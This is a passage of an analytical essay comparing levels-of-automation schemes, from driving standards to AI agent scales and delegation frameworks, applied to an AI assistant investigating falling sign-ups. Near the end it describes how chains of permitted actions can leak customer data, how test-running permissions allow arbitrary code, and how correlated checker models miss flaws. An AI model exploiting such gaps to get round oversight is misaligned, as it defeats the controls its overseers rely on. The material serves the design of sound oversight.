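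| D. Rewrites the check, then reports | High | High | High | High, in a test copy |
| E. Asks whether speed or data quality matters more | It asks her | High: it has found the trade-off | Manual | Manual |

Episode D is the only one in which the assistant performs all four stages in the original sense, and there it is an agent with tools. "All four at once" fairly describes what generative AI can do, but not most of what this assistant does in one session, because the assistant often stops partway and leaves the next stage to the manager.

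Episode D also shows an advantage of the design procedure over the ten levels. Rewriting the live service would get the same four levels as rewriting the test copy, but the procedure separates them by the consequences of errors, since a mistake in the live service could turn customers away. A designer following Parasuraman and colleagues could reasonably allow a high action level for the test copy but not for the live service.

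Episodes B and C are harder to code. The query is an action for the assistant, which drafts it, gets approval and runs it. For the manager, who wants to know why sign-ups fell, it is a way of acquiring information. Both codes are correct, because one describes the small task of running the query and the other describes the larger investigation. An aircraft's designers could settle this by fixing the task in advance, but an assistant's tasks are often nested inside one another, so a coder has to say which task the stages belong to before giving any of them a level.

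The stage can also depend on what the reader does with the text. The manager could treat the three causes in Episode A as an analysis and weigh them against what she knows. She could treat them as pointers to records she should read for herself. Or she could take the first cause as the answer and order a fix, in which case the assistant has in practice made her decision. The assistant's output is the same in all three cases. A designer can make the third use less likely, for instance by having the assistant attach the evidence for each cause, but cannot rule it out. Displays and warnings have always had this problem to some degree, but it is much bigger when the output is ordinary prose that reads equally well as information or as advice.

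The code for Episode E does not fit very well. "Manual" in the decision column suggests that the manager is choosing an action, but the assistant has asked her what the action should achieve. Coding her answer as information acquisition would not fit well either, because automating that stage in the 2000 model means that the machine gathers information for a person, and here the person is giving information to the machine.

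The four stages run in one direction, but a user of an assistant can return to an earlier one. When the manager edits the draft query to leave out staff accounts, she changes a decision the assistant had already made about whom to count. She could also reject its analysis in Episode A and ask it to redo the analysis by country. Even if the assistant's first answer covers every stage, she can take back control of any of them with one more sentence.

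In practice, people may not go back to earlier stages. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a report from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes two experiments in which about 500 people worked on logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test, half of them with AI. Most of those with AI rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, often just copying the question in, so they rarely went back to an earlier stage. But the goal and facts of an exam question are already fixed, so these people had less reason to go back than a manager who knows things about the business that the assistant does not.

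Results at work are more mixed. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Workers reported less critical thinking about the AI's output when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. The data are self-reported, and the correlation does not establish that confidence causes the difference. If the relationship holds up, two people who differ in confidence would end up with different levels of automation from the same assistant and the same first answer, because one would reopen the analysis and the other would accept the answer.

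When users do check an answer, that work has no stage of its own. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) identifies a shift in the user's role from production to evaluation as one reason people sometimes lose productivity with these systems. A coder can record that the assistant wrote the query, but none of the four columns covers the time the manager spends working out whether the query counts the right people, even though this may be most of what she does in Episode B. The design procedure would catch some of this under workload and complacency, but only if the designer already knew that checking had become the main part of her job.

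## Driving-automation levels and the copies made for AI

The best-known levels of automation are the six for cars. They avoid one problem that the four stages have with assistants, because car designers can fix the task in advance and broadly agree on what driving consists of. SAE International first published the levels in 2014. The current edition, which engineers usually call J3016, is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). The international standards organisation ISO publishes an equivalent text jointly with SAE under the same title, and work on a new edition of that text began in August 2023.

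### The driving task, the fallback and the design conditions

The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. A system has a level only if it does part of the task on a sustained basis, so automatic emergency braking, which steps in for a moment, doesn't count as driving automation.

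The fallback is the response when the system can no longer do its part, because something has broken or the car is leaving the conditions the system can handle. A person may take over the driving, or the person or the system may bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system can drive well on a motorway and still have no reliable way to leave it when a sensor fails.

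The design conditions, which SAE calls the operational design domain, are the circumstances the manufacturer designed the system to work in. They can include road types, weather, speeds, times of day and a boundary on a map.

### Six levels from five questions

Five yes-or-no questions about these three things are enough to place a system.

| Level | Does it steer or control speed? | Does it do both at once? | Does it also watch the road and respond? | Does it also perform the fallback? | Does it work only in limited conditions? |
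|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | No | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Partial | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Conditional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

SAE uses only six of the 32 sets of answers that five independent yes-or-no questions would allow. Each of the first four questions can be answered yes only if all the earlier ones were. A system's level is the number of yeses to these four, plus one if all four are yes and the system has no special limits.

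The biggest change for the person comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, even when the car keeps control and the driver's hands are off the wheel. At level 3 the person can look away but must respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. At level 4 the person can sleep, because the system will bring the car to a safe stop if nobody responds.

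The person who takes over does not have to be in the car. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, gave an example in an interview for SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A driverless vehicle finds a double-parked vehicle blocking its lane and signals an operations centre. If someone there steers it past the obstacle with a joystick, the vehicle is level 3. If that person only sends instructions and the vehicle performs the manoeuvre itself, it is level 4. A highly automated vehicle can therefore still depend on people for advice, which is called remote assistance. Giving this advice has become a distinct job, and AVSC (2026), an industry consortium under an SAE affiliate, published guidance on training remote assistants for level 4 and 5 vehicles.

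SAE International describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and a higher one does not mean a better or more advanced system. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses, for example, have been level 4 for decades, and they are easier to build than a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather. Up to level 4, the numbers do rank how much of the driving the machine takes over, because each level adds something that the machine does.

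The design conditions are a separate scale, which SAE says it merged with the division of work for simplicity. An accurate description of a system at levels 1 to 4 therefore includes both the system's level and its design conditions.

Manufacturers assign the levels themselves. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level, so a level describes what the manufacturer intends the person and the system to do. For example, a driver who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still the fallback, the person meant to take over if the system can't continue. A prototype intended to be level 4 is level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

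### Objections from people who study driving

*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) begins with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla maintained that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga, who had studied people working with automation in aviation and military operations, considered such crashes foreseeable and held the driving-automation levels partly responsible. All five fatal Tesla crashes they counted involved level 2 systems.

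Canellas and Haga object to the design of level 2 because it automates whatever the technology allows and leaves the rest to the driver. The rest is mostly monitoring, which Fitts and colleagues already knew people do badly. The driver also has to judge when the system should be off and then take over at once, and the car isn't required to help with the transition. Canellas and Haga compare this to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop at any moment and leave you to finish the job, and any failure is your fault.

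They also object that the levels' names describe only how much the automation does, so a driver learns nothing from "partial driving automation" about how to work with it. They report that Sheridan himself described the US government's use of these levels as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

The evidence on monitoring is a strong argument against selling cars that depend on it, but a weaker one against the definition of level 2, because the same car would be just as dangerous without the label. Canellas and Haga's best link between the definition and the danger is regulation. Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, so the classification affected what manufacturers could put on the road.

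In *It’s Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue that the levels now serve developers far better than the public. They say the numbering suggests that progress means more automation and diverts attention from where a vehicle can work and what it needs from its surroundings. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on dedicated tracks at Heathrow were both "level 4", although they had little in common. Stayton and Stilgoe would put a vehicle's operating conditions first and avoid numbered levels.

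SAE has a partial answer, since under its own rules "level 4" is an incomplete description without the conditions the system is designed for. But people repeat the number and drop the conditions, which is a serious fault in a scheme meant for communication. Calling the numbers nominal is unlikely to change how people read a scale from 0 to 5.

Wendling defended J3016 as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and coherent, and said that people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. She also rejected "level 2-plus", a marketing term for advanced level 2 systems. Under J3016, a manufacturer cannot claim that a car does the whole driving task and then ask the driver to watch for its mistakes. This is a strength of the scheme, because it forces manufacturers to say who is responsible for watching the road.

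She was less convincing when she said that J3016 is an engineering standard not really aimed at the general public. SAE International lists usefulness in law, media and public discourse among the document's guiding principles, so it is fair to judge the standard by whether it confuses the public. Her point about takeovers also applies only to level 3, where, she said, a car must handle urgent situations itself before handing over. At level 2, the driver may have to take over without notice.

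Others have tried to restate the levels for drivers. Koopman (2021) proposed modes based on the user's responsibilities to complement the engineering levels, and some later scales for AI agents also start from the user's role. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips where you must drive when prompted to keep the car safe from those where you must do so only to reach your destination. The distinction is useful for assistants too, because leaving an assistant's question unanswered can leave work unfinished without putting anything at risk.

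### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agent profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels into a scale of autonomy for AI agents in general. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" in the scale is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group of people.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
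|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
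| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

SAE deliberately avoided the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands. The changes to the definitions matter more than the change of word. The driving task becomes "tasks", with no list of what they include. The conditions a system is designed for become "certain circumstances" and appear only at A.4.

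The agent scale differs most from the driving levels in its fallback. A level 3 car does all the driving and needs a person only when it can't continue, whereas an A.3 agent needs a person's input on critical decisions even when everything is working. At A.4, the principal takes over oversight when the circumstances no longer hold, but a level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without anyone's help. The agent scale therefore has no level that requires an agent to handle its own failure safely, although driving levels 3 and 4 were separated to mark that requirement.

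Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rely on autonomy alone. They grade each agent on three other properties, also from 0 to 5:

- Efficacy is how far the agent can affect its environment. The score rises with the size of its impact, and also from simulated environments, to ones it can affect only through people, to physical ones.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them. At the top, the agent generates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones.
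- Generality runs from no ability in any domain, through a single speciality such as one game, to every human cognitive task.

They use the four grades to profile four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
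| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

A profile is much more informative than one number. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but the other columns show that AlphaGo can affect only a board game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer. Adding tools to a model can change its profile, so each profile applies to a particular set-up.

The autonomy grades are harder to defend. AlphaGo makes every critical decision in a game without help but gets A.3 because people start and end games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 because people must start its tasks and check its answers, which is different from being ready to take control at any time. Without an agreed task, a coder can count starting the system, supervising it or checking its work as the principal's part of the task.

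Efficacy has a similar problem. An agent with complete control of a simulation and an agent with a small effect on the physical world both score E.3, because the score in effect adds a rank for control to a rank for environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores only as rough guidance and accept that the weights may need adjusting. Their environments also omit a case that matters for assistants. An agent that directly changes a firm's live website is acting in an environment that is neither simulated nor physical, and no person stands between the agent and the effect.

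### The ISO/IEC table and the aviation levels

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology from 2022, keeps most of the SAE names but applies them to any AI system. Its levels are no automation (0), assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5), with autonomy added as level 6. At level 3, an outside agent stands ready to take over. At level 4, the system does parts of its mission without intervention, and at level 5 it does the entire mission. An SAE level 4 car does the entire driving task, but only in certain places. In the ISO/IEC standard, "autonomy" means that a system can change its own goals or the domain it works in. This is closer to SAE's understanding of the word than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is.

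The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses three levels, each with two parts, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Level 1 systems help a person handle information (1A) or make decisions (1B). Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, acting under the person's direction (2A) or with more initiative under supervision (2B). Level 3 systems decide and act with a person as a safeguard (3A) or with no supervision (3B). The lower levels draw more on the four stages than on the driving levels. EASA also keeps the driving levels' idea of design conditions, and expects applicants to define them for each system.

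| Scheme | In place of the driving task | Who is the fallback | Design conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | "Tasks", with no list | The principal up to A.4; nobody at A.5 | "Certain circumstances", at A.4 only |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system's mission | An outside agent at level 3; unstated at 4 and 5 | The intended domain of use, with no limits attached to particular levels |
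| EASA | The functions an applicant gives the system | The end user, whose authority shrinks at higher levels; nobody at 3B | Defined for each system |

EASA's version is the easiest to apply because an applicant has to specify a task and its conditions before anyone chooses a level. The other two can cover almost any system, but whoever assigns the level has to specify the task and conditions themselves.

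### Who takes over when the manager is away?

The sign-up session has no steering or speed, so the five questions need some translation before they apply to Episodes C and D.

| Question, adapted | C. Runs the query after approval | D. Rewrites the check while she is away |
|---|---|---|
| Does it carry out part of the work? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it carry out all of it? | Yes, once she approves | Yes |
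| Does it watch for problems and respond? | Unknown | Partly: it runs tests |
| Does it make a failure safe by itself? | Unknown | Only if it notices the failure |
| Does it work only in stated conditions? | None stated | None stated, though it used a test copy |

Episode C fits the ten-level scale neatly but not the driving levels, which have no step at which a person approves a particular action. Her approval is more like switching on a driving feature, and the driving level depends on what happens afterward. Suppose the query runs for too long and slows the database down. The assistant is at level 2 if she is supposed to watch for this, level 3 if it will alert her and wait for her to act, and level 4 if it will cancel the query itself. The description of the episode doesn't include this detail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale fits better, because asking for approval resembles an A.3 agent's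 need for input on critical decisions.

In Episode D, the manager cannot be the fallback in practice, because she is away and would not see a request for help. Either the assistant is the fallback or there isn't one. A developer could still declare the manager responsible, just as a sleeping driver remains the fallback in a level 3 car. That would formally determine the level but leave nobody able to act, which is very close to what Canellas and Haga object to.

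The test copy makes this less alarming because an assistant can stop halfway through its work there without interrupting the live service, whereas a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. If the assistant reliably stopped whenever it ran into trouble, Episode D could reasonably be classed as level 4. On the live service, stopping might leave the form broken, so reaching a safe state would have to mean something like restoring the last working version.

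Failures that the assistant does not notice are harder to handle. Its new address check could pass every test and still let thousands of bad addresses into the database. No fallback would begin, because the assistant would report success. The manager might discover the mistake when she reads the report, and she could then discard the test copy. Reviewing work afterwards and undoing it is a valuable form of human control, but the driving levels leave it out because no one can undo a crash.

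Level 5 requires a system to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. A general-purpose assistant doesn't meet an equivalent standard just by accepting any request, since accepting a request is much easier than carrying it out. SAE also expects level 3 and 4 systems to prevent their own use outside their design conditions, so an assistant without stated conditions has no clear place at either level. A list of forbidden requests doesn't supply these conditions, because a developer may forbid something the assistant does well and allow something it does badly.

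A defender's best answer is to classify a product instead of the assistant behind it. The manager's firm could limit the assistant to repairing the sign-up form, give it read-only access to the database, and let it change code only in a test copy. The firm could also make it stop if a test fails or a change affects other parts of the service. SAE allows this, because it assigns levels to features and accepts that a manufacturer may set design conditions for business reasons. "Level 4 for sign-up repairs in a test copy" would be meaningful, and more useful to the manager than a level for the assistant as a whole.

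The firm could use software to block access to a file as reliably as a map boundary can confine a car. It would find it much harder to block every request beyond the assistant's competence, because a simple repair and a risky redesign can involve the same file and be requested in similar words. The firm would also have to specify in the product's conditions whether the assistant may choose between speed and data quality, the question it asks in Episode E. SAE leaves the choice of destination outside the driving task, but here the assistant has to ask about the goal after the work has begun.

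## Whether a whole assistant can have one level

An assistant limited to repairing a firm's sign-up form still does several kinds of work. It reads records, edits code and may eventually release that code to customers. The firm could sensibly let it read the records freely but give it no access to the live service, and the assistant as a whole would then have no obvious level.

### Twenty actions and their average

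Suppose the sign-up session grows to 20 actions and the firm sets new rules for them. The assistant can read the database without asking but must report what it read. It needs approval for every code edit, and only a person can release code to the live service. On the short ten-level list, the session looks like this:

| Kind of action | Number | Level | Number × level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database read | 16 | 7 | 112 |
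| Code edit | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Live release | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | | 128 |

The mean level is 128 ÷ 20, or 6.4, which describes none of the actions. Rounding to 6 doesn't fix this, because at level 6 the assistant would give the manager a limited time to veto an action, which it never does here.

If the firm now lets the assistant release code by itself and report afterwards, the release moves from level 1 to level 7, but the mean rises only to 6.7. Most firms would consider the new release process a very big change. The mean would rise by the same amount if the release stayed manual and the assistant reported six of its database reads only when asked, which is level 8.

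Averaging the levels of an assistant's actions isn't legitimate, because levels are only ranks. Renumbering the levels in the same order can change which of two assistants has the higher mean. For example, an assistant that does everything at level 5 has a mean of 5, while one that does half its actions at level 2 and half at level 7 has a mean of 4.5. If level 7 were renumbered as 9, and the levels above it were renumbered to keep the order, the second assistant's mean would be 5.5 and the first's would still be 5.

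The median is a legitimate summary because it only requires the levels to be ordered, but both the median and the highest level stay at 7 when the assistant gets permission to release code. The lowest level rises from 1 to 5, but it would have risen just as much if the only manual action had been choosing a file name.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The US military had this problem with drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. It defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. A vehicle can therefore be autonomous in one function while needing a person for another, which puts it at several levels at once.

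The armed services had been using levels as roadmaps, with milestones for the functions a computer needed at each level. The task force thought this misread Sheridan, whose taxonomy gave people words for what the human and the machine were doing at a given time in a mission. Under the roadmaps, developers concentrated on the vehicle and neglected the people who worked with it. A level assigned to the vehicle would not show how many people were needed to support it or how much of its data reached the people who could use it. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

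The task force proposed that, instead of using levels, designers explicitly allocate each function and then examine three things: who uses the function, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the allocation changes between phases such as take-off and landing; and how it affects five trade-offs, such as the one between tuning a system for expected conditions and keeping it able to cope with surprises.

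The task force thought the military used too little automation, and that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It reviewed military programmes but ran no experiment comparing designers who used levels with designers who did not. Many of its complaints are about roadmaps, and a level could still describe one function well even if a roadmap based on levels is bad. But its point that a system can be at several levels at once applies to description too, and it fits the 20 actions exactly.

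Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods made a similar case in their 2013 article "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'". One of the myths they rejected is that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguished a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control. An assistant may be able to release code safely but lack permission, or it may have permission but be unable to do it safely, and the second case is much more worrying.

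### The 2018 debate

David Kaber, who devised the 1999 taxonomy with Endsley, opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018, and other specialists replied. According to a summary by EE World Online, he acknowledged criticisms that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes or address the right design question. He still wanted to keep them and describe each one in more detail. His version of driving level 3 gave people more to do in navigation and monitoring than SAE's does. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explained that he wanted to show how each division of work would affect drivers' performance, workload and situation awareness, both normally and when something goes wrong.

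Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finer levels would need large amounts of data on human performance, which researchers mostly did not have and were unlikely to collect. By their account, Kaber wanted to keep the approach because it was handy and designers had nothing better. They did not see how a model that predicts poorly could be handy, and they thought waiting for a replacement discouraged people from looking for one. Still, they concluded fairly cautiously, asking researchers to be willing "to at least consider rejecting the theory".

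Christopher Miller objected to dividing the work into levels at all. In an abstract on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page, he argued that human–automation relationships vary continuously and in many dimensions, and that a level treats everything within it as the same. His counterexample was an automated e-mail filter, which might delete attachments that contain known viruses, move suspected spam to a separate folder, and flag some messages as important. The filter deletes and moves things without asking, but the user can recover a message from the folder, whereas a deleted attachment may be gone. Flagging is only advice. One level for the whole filter hides these differences, and Miller argued that levels for the separate stages of each component would still hide too much.

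Miller accepted that discarding detail can be very useful when it exposes what explains the results. But he argued that researchers did not yet know which details they could discard, and so needed better models before they could draw up good levels. The database reads in the sign-up session support his argument. One might count abandoned forms while another retrieves customers' home addresses, a difference that a firm would want to know about, but all 16 are at level 7.

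The defenders of levels made substantial concessions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that a degree-of-automation model, which already uses a separate level for each stage, could answer some of Kaber's concerns about design if it were simplified in some respects and elaborated in others. Endsley considered levels useful but too narrow, and made them one variable in a larger model of how people oversee automation. The larger model addresses a conundrum that Endsley describes in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they must.

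Sheridan had never meant the 1978 scale to guide design, and in the 2018 issue he doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines for system design. He expected designing large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error", as quoted by EE World Online. This is a good answer to critics who fault the scale for not prescribing a design, but it doesn't address Miller's complaint that levels describe systems badly.

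None of these three defences requires a whole assistant to have one level. Kaber later suggested, as a compromise, that designers use levels for a first concept and other methods, including coactive design, for the details. He also summarised Neelam Naikar's point that a level records who does what, but a designer may also need to know who *can* do what, because the division of work changes during use. This point is especially relevant to assistants.

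### Delegating each task separately

If one level is too few, a designer can set a level for each kind of action. Well before the 2018 debate, Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a version of this idea modeled on delegation between people. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) defines delegating as giving a subordinate responsibility for a task, some authority to decide how to do it, and some resources to use.

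Automation can increase in any of these respects. A subordinate who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" handles a broader task than one who needs to know which booking site to use. The subordinate has more authority if the traveller doesn't check each booking, and more resources if the spending limit is $5,000 instead of $100. Miller proposed seven categories of authority:

| Authority | What the subordinate may do |
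|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Make a plan and carry it out once the supervisor approves |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the supervisor decides, and chooses who carries it out |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's own work and suggest improvements |
| None | Nothing |

Most of these resemble steps on the ten-level scale, but "monitor" does not. It covers an assistant that lets someone write the query and then points out a mistake in it.

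His worked example is a drone that photographs a target. The operator uses a system called Playbook, which can plan a whole mission from a single command. The operator might require Playbook to get approval before launching the aircraft, give it full authority over the flight to the target, and let it only make a recommendation about the photograph. The mission then has three levels of authority, which don't need to be averaged into one. This was still a proposal in 2005. Existing versions of Playbook had mostly kept authority constant, planning freely within the operator's constraints and then submitting the plan for approval.

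Resources are a useful addition for assistants because they separate Episode D from the same edit on the live service. The manager could give the assistant "inform" authority to edit code but only a test copy to edit. Miller still called the whole combination a level of automation, and held that it rises when any part rises. If one part rises while another falls, neither arrangement is clearly higher than the other, as with some pairs of systems in the four-stage model.

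The permission settings of coding agents are a simpler form of delegation. A developer can typically let the agent take some actions freely, require approval for others, and block the rest, with different rules for reading files, editing them, running particular commands and connecting to the internet. On the short list, a free action is at level 7 if the agent always reports it, or level 8 if the developer has to check a log to find out. An action that needs approval is at level 5, and a blocked action is at level 1 if a person does it instead.

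Jamieson and Skraaning objected to multiplying levels in this way because, with enough separate hierarchies, researchers end up describing individual situations and can no longer make general predictions. This is a serious problem for a theory of human performance, but it matters less for a permission setting, which only has to control what the agent may do and show the developer those limits. But researchers can't use the setting to predict whether the developer will read an approval request properly before clicking "yes".

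### Setting the limits

Someone still has to decide which permission setting applies to each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for software security work that sets the highest level at which an AI system may perform an action. The limit depends on five properties: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone can undo the action, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action.

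| Highest level | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The system acts, and people hear afterwards or not at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, harm is low, an independent check exists, and exposure to attackers is low |
| L3 | The system acts within limits set in advance; a person can halt it and later checks a sample | Undoing or checking is easy and there is no time for review, or the action fails only one L4 condition |
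| L2 | A person approves each action | Harm is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for informed review |
| L1 | The system advises and a person decides | Checking is hard, and either harm or exposure to attackers is high |
| People only | The system may at most prepare a draft | Changing the specification or the limits, accepting remaining risk, retraining a model in use |

L0, in which a person performs the action, is always available. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important property. For example, releasing an AI-written repair to a live service can be L3 if the firm has reliable automatic tests and can automatically restore the old version. Otherwise it is L2. The limit for the same task can also depend on where it is done. An AI system testing for weaknesses may attack an isolated copy at L3 but needs approval for each live target.

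The rule is much more specific than "keep a human in the loop", but it leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation. Its conditions also overlap, so an urgent, reversible action that could do great harm and has no independent check qualifies for both L3 and L1. A cautious firm would choose L1, although the rule doesn't require this.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, make the level depend on the situation as well as the action. They write it as a function:

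autonomy level = f(task, context, collaboration pattern)

The context includes the development phase and any regulations that apply. The collaboration pattern specifies how the people and AI agents coordinate and make decisions, for instance by voting or human approval. The same assistant might therefore edit a prototype freely but have much less authority over a medical product.

Their five levels, AL0 to AL4, depend on four powers: carrying out a task, splitting it into parts, starting new tasks, and reorganising the collaboration. AL0 and AL1 have none of these, though AL1 can make suggestions. AL2 can carry out an assigned task, AL3 can also split it and start further tasks within its assignment, and AL4 has all four powers. The levels cover only four of the 16 possible combinations of these powers. An assistant that may carry out and split tasks but not start new ones matches no level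 exactly, so a firm might do better to record the four powers separately. The formula also lists the factors that determine the level but not how to combine them. A firm needs explicit rules for that, such as requiring human approval before deployment, one of the constraints Hasan and colleagues suggest.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) again gives the whole agent a single label, but for risk. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the sensitivity of its data, and how many people a mistake could affect. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at the top level of a separate scale of five user roles. Low scores on other dimensions therefore cannot offset a 3. The framework also calculates an average score, but the average never changes the tier, because any score of 2 already makes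 an agent at least medium-risk and an agent with only 1s always averages 1.

This solves the problem with the mean, but the tier can now stay the same when the assistant is given more autonomy. If the firm's customer records count as regulated data, the assistant scores 3 for reading them and is already high-risk, so letting it release live code by itself would not change its tier. The label is useful for deciding how closely to examine the assistant, and Liu and colleagues use it to recommend controls, but the firm still needs separate limits for reading records and releasing code.

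### The five episodes again

Setting authority by task or action gives most of the sign-up session a reasonable code.

| Episode | Miller's authority | Hasan and colleagues' level | Ghanem's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lists three likely causes | Recommend, loosely | AL1 | L1 |
| B. Drafts a query, which she edits | Recommend | AL1 or AL2 | L1 |
| C. Runs the query after she approves | Approval | AL2 | L2, with a reservation |
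| D. Rewrites the check, then reports | Inform | AL3 | L4 |
| E. Asks whether speed or data quality matters more | No category | No category | People only |

Episode B is ambiguous under Hasan and colleagues' levels because an AL1 assistant does not produce the main output of a task, and the task here can be defined in two ways. If the task is writing the query, the assistant produced most of it and belongs at AL2. If the task is finding out where people abandon the form, the draft query is only a suggestion and the assistant belongs at AL1.

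The reservation about Episode C applies to nearly every approval prompt. Ghanem requires people at L2 to form their judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, since seeing it first tends to bias them. The manager sees the finished query and then approves it. To meet the requirement, she would have to write down what the query should count and whom it should exclude before seeing it. This is sensible for a live release, but hardly anyone would do it for every database read.

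In Episode D the assistant operates at L4, because the manager is away and cannot halt it. Ghanem's examples allow comparable code generation at L3 at most, or L2 if the code affects security. The firm could meet the L3 limit by having a colleague available to stop the work.

Ghanem's rule finally covers Episode E. Deciding whether speed or data quality matters more changes the standard for judging the repair, and Ghanem reserves such decisions for the person or organisation the system serves. However, the rule doesn't help the assistant recognise that it should ask them.

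### Harmless steps and wrong classifications

Limits on single actions may not prevent harm from a sequence of actions. Suppose the firm lets the assistant read customer records, write log files and send logs to an outside service that analyses failed tests. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but if the assistant tests the address check on real customers, copies their details into a log and sends the log out, it has leaked personal data without needing approval. Repeating one permitted action can do similar damage, since hundreds of small reads can add up to a copy of the whole customer table.

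Liu and colleagues score agents for chained workflows and for harm that accumulates. But these scores apply to the whole agent, so they show the firm that a dangerous chain is possible but not which one. Repetition is easier to control, because the firm can cap the total number of records the assistant reads in a session. Combinations of different actions need their own rules, such as blocking outside connections once the assistant has read customer data. Nobody can review every combination by hand, because an agent with 20 kinds of action has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, ignoring order.

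The firm can also put an action in the wrong class. Tests are programs, so an assistant that can edit the tests and run them freely can run almost any code that the test machine permits, even though "run the tests" sounds harmless. Changes to settings files can also be misclassified. Liu and colleagues cite the security researcher Ari Marzouk, who reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten AI coding tools in December 2025. Some involved manipulating the programming environment's settings, so a firm that treated settings changes as ordinary text edits would have given them too high a level.

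Asking a second AI model to check the work, or the classification, helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Ghanem proposes a measure of this for code:

ρ = share of all outputs that are flawed and pass the check ÷ (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on independently planted flaws)

Suppose 10 per cent of the builder's outputs contain a flaw and the checker misses 20 per cent of planted flaws. If their mistakes were independent, 2 per cent of outputs would be flawed and pass. If the real figure is 6 per cent, ρ is 3, and the checker is much less useful than its test results suggested. Ghanem expects ρ to exceed 1 when builder and checker come from the same model family or have similar training. Related experiments suggest the same, but nobody has yet tested the claim across writing, defending and attacking software together.

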